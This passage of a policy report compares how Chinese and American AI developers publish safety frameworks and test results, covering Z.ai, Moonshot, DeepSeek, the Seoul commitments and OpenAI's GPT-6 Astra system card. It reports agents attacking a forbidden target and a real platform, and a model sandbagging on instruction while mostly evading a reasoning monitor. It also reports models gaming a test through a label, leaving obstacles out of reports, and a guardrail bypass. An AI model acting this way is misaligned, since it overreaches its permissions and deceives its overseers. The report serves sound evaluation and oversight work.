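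The ledger is better evidence of practical ability than a benchmark, although it credits Z.ai's systems in general rather than GLM-5.3 specifically. It also gives the software's maintainers a chance to repair it before attackers have the same tool. But eleven days is a short time to repair more than two thousand flaws, especially for projects that depend on volunteers.

Z.ai nevertheless tied a test result for GLM-5.3 to a decision about the model's release, and made both public. The main weakness is that it made the connection after seeing the result. Z.ai had no published safety framework, so nobody outside the company knew beforehand what level of hacking ability would delay a release, or for how long.

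### The licence and GLM-5.3-Flash

The licence for GLM-5.3 resembles MIT, a permissive open-source licence, but adds one security condition. A company that hosts the model as a service for others must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have revenue above 10 billion dollars over any twelve consecutive months. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review. noze notes that the condition exempts products that embed the model in particular features and services that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts.

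This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, which could offer GLM-5.3 to millions of customers. Z.ai could, for example, refuse a host that does not screen requests. But the clause doesn't cover smaller hosts, and a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal who downloads the weights. By 2 September users had downloaded the model 94,403 times, and volunteers had made compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware.

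Z.ai treated the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash differently. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* reports that its weights were available from the first day. Developers had already been using the model anonymously under the name Ox Alpha. Flash has 321 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the main model, and comes under the plain MIT licence without a security review. It was downloaded far more than the main model, with 441,348 downloads by 2 September.

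The difference may be justified, because holding Flash back would have achieved little if it is much worse at writing exploits. The main model's card gives no cyber scores for Flash, so readers cannot use the card to check.

Lambert doubts that these precautions matter much once a developer publishes the weights. He argues in Interconnects that if GLM-5.3 lacked these abilities, another open model would soon have them, and that one company cannot manage the problem alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that such models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai answers that defenders need open models too. Hugging Face, the platform that hosts most open models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on American models prevented them from helping.

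Both arguments are about whether to release the weights, so neither is a reason to withhold the review's findings. Publishing the findings would help defenders prepare whether or not the weights are released.

### GLM-5.4

Z.ai announced its next flagship model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November 2026. Subscribers can use it in the company's coding and chat services, and Z.ai will release the weights once it has finished its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026). This time the company gave no date for releasing the weights.

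Z.ai also told the public less at launch than it had in August. Xataka found that Z.ai presented no benchmarks, so readers could not compare GLM-5.4's hacking ability with that of GLM-5.3. Xataka also suspects that Z.ai has a commercial motive for making people pay, although the official reason is safety.

Z.ai has also held back the regular API, which Xataka reports will stay closed until the safety evaluation is complete. But on the day of the announcement, Willison accessed the model from his own software with a key from a coding subscription. If the restriction was meant to prevent automated use before the evaluation ended, it failed. It would be easier to judge whether the restrictions are a precaution or a sales strategy if Z.ai briefly explained in public what the "safety hardening" involves.

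### Moonshot

Moonshot AI published a 47-page technical report alongside the weights of Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company described it in *Kimi K3* as weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Its licence requires a separate agreement with Moonshot for companies that host the model as a service and have more than 20 million dollars of revenue over twelve months. This clause resembles Z.ai's and covers far more companies, but the text that Willison quotes contains no mention of a security review.

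In September, Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, reported that it had bypassed the safety rules of two of Moonshot's Kimi models. Moonshot told the BBC that it was conducting an internal review and discussing the findings with Mindgard, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The public will learn from the review only if Moonshot publishes the outcome. The company also welcomed third-party testing.

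Moonshot gave much more specific information about its next model. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It kept the model's general coding skills. Its stated aim was "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

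Moonshot measured the effect of the precautions with an internal benchmark in which a model finds and exploits software vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of the problems, while a similar version without the precautions solved 90.5%. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the benchmark's name as xdev-bench-hard. Nobody outside the company has verified the results.

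The comparison is useful because it measures the effect of a safeguard, whereas most statements about safety training don't show how different the model would have been without it. Moonshot's precautions doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The model still solved about four out of five and outperformed its predecessor, so the precautions slowed the growth of its hacking ability without reversing it.

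Removing data from the training set also suits an open-weight model better than filtering requests does, because a filter on Moonshot's servers doesn't affect copies run elsewhere. A skill the model never learned is missing from every copy. Someone with suitable data and computing power could train some of it back in, but that takes more effort than removing the model's refusals.

The stated aim is weaker than it appears because Moonshot measures "the absolute frontier" against other models. The amount of hacking ability it will accept in open weights therefore rises as competitors' models improve. Moonshot could release a model capable of serious attacks and still meet this aim, as long as another model was more capable. This matters more because access to the strongest American models is restricted, and an attacker who cannot use them can still download Kimi.

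Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as it had promised. Committing to a date made the company's plans predictable, but it announced the date before outsiders could examine the model.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 and published a safety evaluation of the model with the R1 paper in *Nature* that September. By then people had been running their own copies for eight months.

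DeepSeek's technical papers show that jailbreaks succeeded up to three times as often on its model as on equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, an article in the China Media Project's newsletter Lingua Sinica. DeepSeek claimed to have resolved this with a "risk control system". Lingua Sinica presumed that the system was active on DeepSeek's own website, in which case it would not protect the copies that other people run.

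Like any refusal test, a jailbreak rate leaves open whether R1 knows enough to help with a pathogen.

DeepSeek has not built on that evaluation in its later releases. Transformer found no mention of safety tests in the V3.2 system card, and the Future of Life Institute found no biological or cyber results for V4.

Even basic information was hard to find about V4 Pro 0813, an updated V4 Pro that appeared in August 2026. Willison could not find an obvious announcement page. As far as he could tell, DeepSeek had shared the benchmark results with its official group on the Chinese messaging service WeChat, and users had copied them to Reddit and then to Hacker News. The weights later appeared on Hugging Face.

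Z.ai's comparison gives DeepSeek's model 83.3% on CyberGym, about one point below GLM-5.3. The two models came out within days of each other, but only Z.ai's came with a prominent public warning. CyberGym no longer separates strong models well, so DeepSeek's model may be much worse at turning flaws into attacks. Still, a score that close was a good reason for DeepSeek to discuss the risk.

DeepSeek discloses a little more in its general document on how it trains its models, which refers to internal systems for managing risk as well as the safety evaluations and simulated attacks mentioned earlier. Arab 48 reports that DeepSeek also uses specialised data to bring its models closer to human values, and combines automatic filters with human review to deal with some problems in its training data. The company admits that its models can produce false information and that it cannot guarantee to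 prevent this. This is a different problem from a model giving an attacker accurate help.

### Alibaba and Tencent

Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, in July 2026. It decided to publish the model's weights, after keeping those of Qwen 3.7 Max private in May. According to Willison, the analyst Ben Thompson has speculated that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the decision. Outsiders can therefore infer little about safety from the change in release policy. A published risk assessment would show them whether Alibaba had judged the newer model safe enough to publish its weights, or had decided on other grounds.

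Some of the public safety figures for Qwen come from Alibaba's competitors. DeepSeek included Alibaba in its jailbreak comparison, and Z.ai lists Qwen3.8-Max at 78.5% on CyberGym. These figures are useful, but the competitors choose the tests and have an interest in the results. Alibaba could also test versions of Qwen that nobody else has, such as one without refusal training.

One of the company's smaller models, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8, came within one point of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on a general index of capability, Willison reports. General capability is only a rough guide to hacking ability, but the model is small enough to run on a well-equipped laptop, where a hosting company cannot monitor its use.

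Tencent released Hy4 Preview with open weights on 29 August. The model has 770 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Hy3, which Tencent released in July. Because the weights are public, Tencent can correct only later versions, although the word "preview" suggests an unfinished product that the company may still correct.

### ByteDance, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun

SemiAnalysis's search for safety results also covered ByteDance, Baidu, MiniMax and StepFun. Neither The Indian Express nor Arab 48 gives a breakdown by company of the 31 results SemiAnalysis found, so some may belong to these four.

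### Has any Chinese developer covered all three dangers?

SemiAnalysis found no frontier text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests for all three dangers. Its search ended on 15 September 2026, so it covers GLM-5.3 but not Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.4.

GLM-5.3 is a good test of the claim because Z.ai had identified a danger and published detailed results. Its model card covers one of the three areas and includes no biological test. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model answers about 92% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science problems. As with Heron's exam, that score is a sensible reason to run a better test.

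The card contains some indirect evidence about loss of control. Z.ai took precautions against cheating in its cyber tests, and in a coding test it used fixed rules and a second model to catch what it calls "malicious behaviors", such as downloading software without permission. The company evidently thought its agent might break the rules. It also studied how the model exploited loopholes to earn rewards during training. But the card doesn't report how often the agent tried to cheat or whether it hid its attempts, which a test for loss of control would show.

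The later releases do not appear to change the answer. The safety results reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro cover only cyberattacks, and Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without benchmarks. SemiAnalysis's claim therefore holds for the strongest candidates.

Developers probably emphasize cyberattack partly because it is the easiest of the three dangers to measure. The benchmarks are public, and software can score them without a laboratory or human volunteers. A good score also attracts customers, because security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws, whereas few customers would choose a model for its score on growing a pathogen.

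The table lists the latest flagship of each developer whose recent release has a public record of this kind. It also includes GLM-5.3 because it is Z.ai's latest model with published cyber results. A dash means that no result or tester is known, though the developer may have disclosed one.

| Developer and model | Launch | Weights | Main document | Cyber tests | Biological tests | Loss-of-control tests | Outside safety tester named |
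|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Held back, no date | Launch announcement | None at launch | None at launch | None at launch | — |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August 2026 | Model card | CyberGym, ExploitGym, ExploitBench | None | None | No (unnamed security partners) |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | Launch announcement | Internal benchmark, with and without safeguards | — | — | — |
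| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | August 2026 | No obvious announcement page | — | — | — | — |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | July 2026 | Release announced in July 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Tencent, Hy4 Preview | 29 August 2026 | 29 August 2026 | Model page on Hugging Face | — | — | — | — |

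## Has any Chinese developer published a safety framework?

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's survey, Z.ai chose the option "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

The institute doesn't grade the other six Chinese developers, but METR keeps a list of published frameworks from around the world. None of the twelve companies on it is Chinese, though it includes Naver of South Korea and G42 of Abu Dhabi. The list is slightly out of date, since it gives version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which the company replaced in April 2026.

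A framework published since June is harder to rule out. Press reports on the models that Z.ai and Moonshot launched between August and November mention none. Both companies were explaining why they had withheld weights or limited a model's hacking skills, and a framework would have been obvious to cite. Another developer could have published one without attracting much notice.

### What would count

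A policy counts as a safety framework only if it is the company's own, it sets a threshold and a planned response for each danger, and the company published it before seeing a particular model's results.

Two recent decisions come close to a safety framework. Moonshot's limit on hacking ability, however, covers only one danger and changes with its competitors' models. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but it had not set a public threshold beforehand.

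Z.ai appears to have parts of a framework that it has not published. It told the Future of Life Institute that it has a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for triggering it, a named commander and a 24-hour duty roster. It also said it had held a live drill within the past year and set up 24-hour contacts with government agencies. Before releasing its flagship model, it said, it fine-tuned a version to see whether further training would make the model deceptive or able to act autonomously. Such tests are especially useful for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. The institute could not verify these answers, and Z.ai gave no results.

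In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. By the 2026 survey, the company said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI controllable. It said it had not published the plan because the field is changing quickly and "many uncertainties" remain. That is a weak reason for publishing nothing, since American companies face the same uncertainty and deal with it by revising their documents. Anthropic's framework, for example, had reached version 3.2 by April 2026.

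### The Seoul commitments

Z.ai had promised two years earlier to publish a framework. In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among the sixteen named in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

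Each company undertook to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The full text, which an online archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what a company must do:

- assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training;
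- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them and give examples;
- describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds;
- decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches one and, in the extreme case, not develop or release the model at all.

Signatories must also assign responsibility within their companies and explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models. They promised to be open about how they do this, but may withhold details that would increase the danger or reveal too much sensitive commercial information. A company could use this exception to keep the prompts from a biological test secret. It could hardly justify publishing no framework this way, because the promise to publish one appears separately at the beginning of the text, without the exception.

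On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the British government added new signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies on the list and singled out MiniMax, a start-up funded by Alibaba and Tencent. MiniMax was probably not the only newcomer from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed.

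Neither Z.ai nor MiniMax appears to have kept the promise. Z.ai still had no published framework sixteen months after the deadline, and METR lists none from MiniMax. Western signatories did better. METR lists frameworks from eight of the eleven American, Canadian and European companies among the original sixteen, but none from IBM, Inflection or Mistral.

### The AI Industry Alliance's pledge

Many more Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, agreed to the AI Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The pledge was announced by CAICT, the research institute that also evaluates Chinese models.

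The original text has six commitments, which cover safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, transparency about models, and research on the safety of advanced AI. Singer finds that the wording is similar to Seoul's and sometimes identical. In both texts, companies promise to red-team their own models (attack them to find severe threats), report what the models can and cannot do, and organise themselves to manage risk.

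The two differ most on thresholds and publication.

| | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release | Test safety and reliability, with priority to fields such as health care, finance and law |
| Thresholds | Set and explain the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Define "realistic safety risk baselines" |
| When a model reaches a threshold | Follow a process chosen in advance; in the extreme case, do not develop or release the model | No stated consequence |
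| Publication | Publish a safety framework, and report on how it works in practice | Be transparent about models; no framework required |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased weights against theft | More comprehensive security requirements |
| Open-source models | No specific clause | Take appropriate safety measures |

The "baselines" are the nearest thing to a threshold in the Chinese text. But a company can define them privately, and the pledge doesn't tie them to release decisions. A developer could satisfy most of the pledge by testing a model thoroughly for mistakes in medical and legal work, securing its data centres and describing the model's limitations, without checking whether the model can help someone grow a pathogen.

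The clause on open-source models is an advantage over the Seoul commitments, given how many Chinese developers release their weights. It would be more useful if the companies had also agreed on what measures are appropriate for a model whose weights they cannot withdraw.

Singer suggests an economic reason for leaving out red lines. The Chinese government wants AI to strengthen the economy, and it is trying to show companies that it will not repeat its pandemic-era crackdown on technology firms. A pledge to stop releasing certain models would fit badly with that message.

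### Later Chinese pledges

The China AI Safety and Development Association released a new version of the alliance's pledge in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The association is a coalition of leading Chinese institutions that presents itself as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. An official from China's main planning agency confirmed at the event that the institutions had founded it with government support, according to the *Special Edition* newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

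The first five commitments stayed the same. The sixth, which covered research, now also obliges companies to prevent risks "in frontier fields" and to strengthen their assessment of how people could abuse AI in high-risk situations. The drafters didn't define those risks, and they removed earlier references to agents and robots. A new seventh commitment is to take part in international discussions and exchange good practice.

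Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the missing definition. At the same session, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. His institute helps run the pledge, so it could have included that list in the text.

Five companies joined the original seventeen: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms manufacturer ZTE. None of the five is among the nine Chinese developers in this comparison, so any of the nine that had not joined the pledge in December 2024 still had not joined in July 2025.

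CAICT and the alliance also launched a website with short summaries of 43 practices that companies use to carry out the commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies. They do not make up for the lack of published frameworks, because a reader cannot learn from them, for example, what DeepSeek would do if a model failed a test.

Thirteen Chinese companies signed a separate pledge on AI agents in early February 2026 under the alliance's leadership, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The alliance has since collected good practice from cloud providers and run security tests. Better control of agents could reduce the danger of an AI system acting outside human oversight, but the pledge still leaves each company to decide what to do about its own models.

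### The Shanghai AI Laboratory framework

China has one full framework of the kind that Western companies publish, but a research institute wrote it. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It explains how to identify risks, set thresholds, analyse and evaluate a model, add safeguards and assign responsibility.

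The laboratory's companion report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lists seven areas of risk:

- cyberattack;
- biological and chemical weapons;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- AI research that a system carries out autonomously and without control;
- strategic deception and scheming;
- self-replication;
- collusion.

The last four all concern loss of control, which makes the framework considerably more specific on that subject than either of the industry pledges.

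For each area, a developer considers where it will deploy the model, who or what could cause harm, and which capability would make it possible. This is useful because the same capability can be much more dangerous in one setting than in another. For example, Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, would have the same capabilities if its developer released the weights, but a criminal could then use it without the filters.

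The developer then compares the model with two thresholds, a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line needs only routine care. If the model falls between the lines, the developer should strengthen its safeguards or restrict access. If the model is beyond the red line, the developer should not go ahead unless it can bring the risk back down.

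Heron's developer might set the yellow line at a high score on written questions about hazardous biology, and the red line at the point where a novice can do the laboratory work with Heron's help. Heron's exam result would immediately put it past the yellow line. The company could then start building filters while the slower volunteer trial was still running, instead of waiting for experts to agree on what the trial showed.

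Both lines are based on a principle that the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should improve at the same rate as capability. The name refers to the 45-degree line this would produce on a graph of safety against capability. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, presented the idea in 2024. The aim is reasonable but hard to apply literally, because safety and capability have no common unit of measurement.

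The laboratory has used these thresholds to test other developers' models. Its first report covered eighteen models, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the report to version 1.5 in February 2026. Outsiders can therefore judge a company's model against published Chinese thresholds even if the company has none of its own.

### Why the framework binds no company

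State backing gives the laboratory money and standing but no regulatory powers, so it can measure a company's model against a red line but cannot stop the company from releasing it. Concordia AI describes the framework as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models, so a company that ignores it breaks no law or commitment. Writing the guideline does not bind the laboratory either, although it trains models of its own.

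A company could easily change this by announcing that it will follow the framework and naming the person responsible, but there is no sign that any has. Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and would have good reason to publicise an adoption, but its announcement of the framework named no company that had adopted it. The Future of Life Institute's review of safety frameworks lists only the industry pledge for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

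The laboratory's ideas could gain more force through official standards. TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, publishes the government's AI Safety Governance Framework. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety chaired by Zhou, who called at the first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But the priorities TC260 published in April are mostly about agents, data protection, guardrails and application security. The list that Concordia AI reports does not include red lines for biological weapons or self-replication.

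### Convergence or empty promises?

Singer reads the December 2024 pledge as a sign that Chinese and Western companies are converging. Besides the similar wording, he points out that Beijing often launches a domestic version of an idea before accepting an international one, so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit in November 2023. He also notes that recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

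Writing in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish frameworks. Some signed within weeks, but by June 2026 none of the Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute reviewed had published a framework. Signing was the easy part of the commitment, and it is weak evidence of whether these companies would hold back a dangerous model.

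The companies did not all promise the same thing, which is a reason not to dismiss all the pledges as worthless. The table shows four of the companies; a dash means it is unclear whether the company signed.

| Company | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance pledge | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Signed, May 2024 | Signed | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | On the list from February 2025 | — | None on METR's list |
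| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Signed | None by June 2026 |

Z.ai broke an explicit promise to publish a safety framework by a set date. DeepSeek and Alibaba never promised a framework, so the lack of one doesn't show that they broke a commitment. They may have done everything the domestic pledge requires, but it involves so little publication that the public can hardly tell. Z.ai therefore looks worse than two companies that promised less, even though it answered the institute's survey and they did not.

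The convergence reading is right about aims. Leading Chinese developers have accepted in writing that they should test their models, organise teams to manage risk and tell the public about a model's limits, and a government-backed laboratory has shown that a detailed Chinese framework is possible. The sceptical reading fits the record better on thresholds and publication, because outsiders still know of no threshold to which they could hold any of these four companies.

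## What do American and European developers publish?

All five American developers in this comparison have published safety frameworks and some test results for their flagship models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the most. Their system cards cover biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and state whether a model has crossed the company's thresholds. The main weakness of the American documents is that each company chooses its own tests and can change its thresholds. Mistral, the European developer, had published neither a framework nor a risk assessment of its flagship by June 2026.

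### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. OpenAI's framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to do the research that produces better models).

In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or attack protected targets in new ways given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that Astra was High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity and below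 High in self-improvement.

### Biological tests

OpenAI used four sets of questions to decide whether to rate Astra High. All four test troubleshooting of laboratory work, because OpenAI thinks hands-on skill is one of the main things a novice lacks. Most of the thresholds are set at the 80th percentile of expert scores.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
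| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only if its refusals count as correct answers. OpenAI counts them that way to get an upper limit on the model's knowledge. The company also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. It therefore rated Astra High as a precaution and added that laboratory trials with human participants might change the conclusion.

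The tests for the Critical level required Astra to predict the results of real experiments, most of them unpublished. In one task, it ranked how well three bat coronaviruses would enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammals. It scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75, and a helpful-only version scored 0.45. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tasks. But OpenAI acknowledges that most of these thresholds were difficult to determine, and it relied on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts to set them.

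SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra before release and recorded its highest scores yet on two virology tests. A helpful-only version also gave the first answer to earn full marks on SecureBio's test of evading biosecurity screening, although the reviewers were unsure whether the method would work in practice. OpenAI included these results in the card even though they are less reassuring than its own.

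### Cyber tests

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3. OpenAI warns that this score may be too high because Astra's training data may have included information about old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities.

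OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a real browser and a real operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some security protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system's core within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security company, found Astra less dangerous than OpenAI did. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The findings may differ partly because OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI adopted its own, more alarming result, which shows that a company assessing its own model does not always choose the result that favors it.

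### Tests for loss of control

None of the three categories in OpenAI's framework is loss of control as such, although self-improvement is closely related. The card reports most of the relevant tests in separate chapters on alignment (whether a model does what its developers and users intend) and on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. These results do not produce a High or Critical rating, but OpenAI says it now runs alignment tests that can block a model's use inside the company.

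In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the Hugging Face platform. To test for similar behavior, OpenAI then gave models extremely hard hacking problems and put an easier target, which they were not supposed to attack, in the surrounding software. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI told Astra to answer some hazardous-knowledge questions wrongly and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret.

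Astra underperformed because OpenAI told it to, and the company does not claim that it did so on its own initiative. Still, the result makes every reassuring capability score in the card less certain, including the biological scores that kept Astra below Critical.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. AISI did not have time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether the model actually evades monitors. OpenAI lists Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, among the outside evaluators of Astra's alignment.

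### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI does not name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, or explain how the attacks worked, because users may not have installed fixes. It also withholds the scenarios it uses to plan for biological attacks, though it showed them to selected outsiders. The chapter on safeguards summarises a longer internal report, which the company's Safety Advisory Group used when it recommended the release.

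These omissions are reasonable, since a reader can learn what Astra did and how OpenAI interpreted it without learning how to repeat it. Outsiders have a harder time checking whether the safeguards are good enough, because the full argument is in the internal report.

OpenAI has also revised the card since launch and lists the changes in a public log. On 9 September it expanded its warning that a model with no observed failures in its alignment tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

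### How the American frameworks compare

Anthropic's 2023 policy borrowed its structure from biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle more dangerous pathogens. The other American frameworks share the idea that more dangerous models need stronger safeguards, but they differ in which dangers they cover and what the developers promise to do. Google DeepMind has since replaced the version of its framework used in the table, and Meta and xAI may have replaced theirs.

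| Developer | Thresholds | Response when a model reaches one | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.3, 2026) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) or new ones (CB-2); automation of AI research | Stronger safeguards and a published argument that the risk is acceptable | Company leadership |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release; for Astra's Critical cyber rating, safeguards during internal use as well | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
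| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | "Critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | A review of whether safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release | Internal governance bodies |
| Meta (February 2025) | High and Critical levels for cyberattack and for chemical and biological weapons | High: no release until the risk falls; Critical: stop development | Senior leadership |
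| xAI (August 2025) | Scores on tests of refusals and honesty | No procedure that ties a threshold to a release decision, according to the Future of Life Institute | — |

xAI's thresholds are the most precise and probably the least useful. Its framework of August 2025 sets a maximum of one in twenty for the share of restricted questions that a model may answer. Anyone can check such a number, but it measures refusals and not dangerous capabilities.

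Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the Critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model could make an attack much easier and still stay below that threshold if the attacker had any other way to succeed.

The companies also publish different things under their frameworks. Anthropic publishes a system card for each model and a periodic report on the danger from its models as a group. The August *Risk Report* (2026) argues step by step that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. For example, it claims the models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, then considers how that claim could be wrong. A critic can dispute a particular step in this argument, which is much harder to do with a list of benchmark scores.

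At each of the five companies, the company's own employees decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Outside testers contribute evidence, but none of the frameworks lets them veto a release.

### Changing the tests and thresholds

Developers set their own rules and can change them when a model comes close to breaking them. In 2026, Anthropic revised two important thresholds, one for new chemical and biological weapons and one for automating AI research.

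In the earlier wording, a model reached the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people create a new biological or chemical weapon. Under version 3.3, it must instead be able to replace scarce human expertise of the kind that world-leading specialists have. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, an essay in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that it rests on the assumption that a shortage of top experts is the only obstacle that matters. He also points out that Anthropic called the change a revision in the policy but a clarification in the model's system card.

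The objection is strong. A model that speeds up an ordinary laboratory's work could make a new pathogen more likely even if it never replaces a leading virologist. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, concludes that the model has reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The change in wording affects what "not CB-2" means.

There are also good reasons to change a test. OpenAI retired one of its biological tests after finding that some early versions of the model had worked out the hidden number of correct answers from a label in the test software. It retired others because models had begun to score so well that the results no longer distinguished between them. OpenAI explained these decisions in the Astra card and reported results from the old biological tests one last time, so readers could see what it was dropping.

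Companies sometimes reach unwelcome conclusions under their frameworks. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also disclosed that the new models resisted jailbreaks less well at first, and that they were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

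### Late and missing documents

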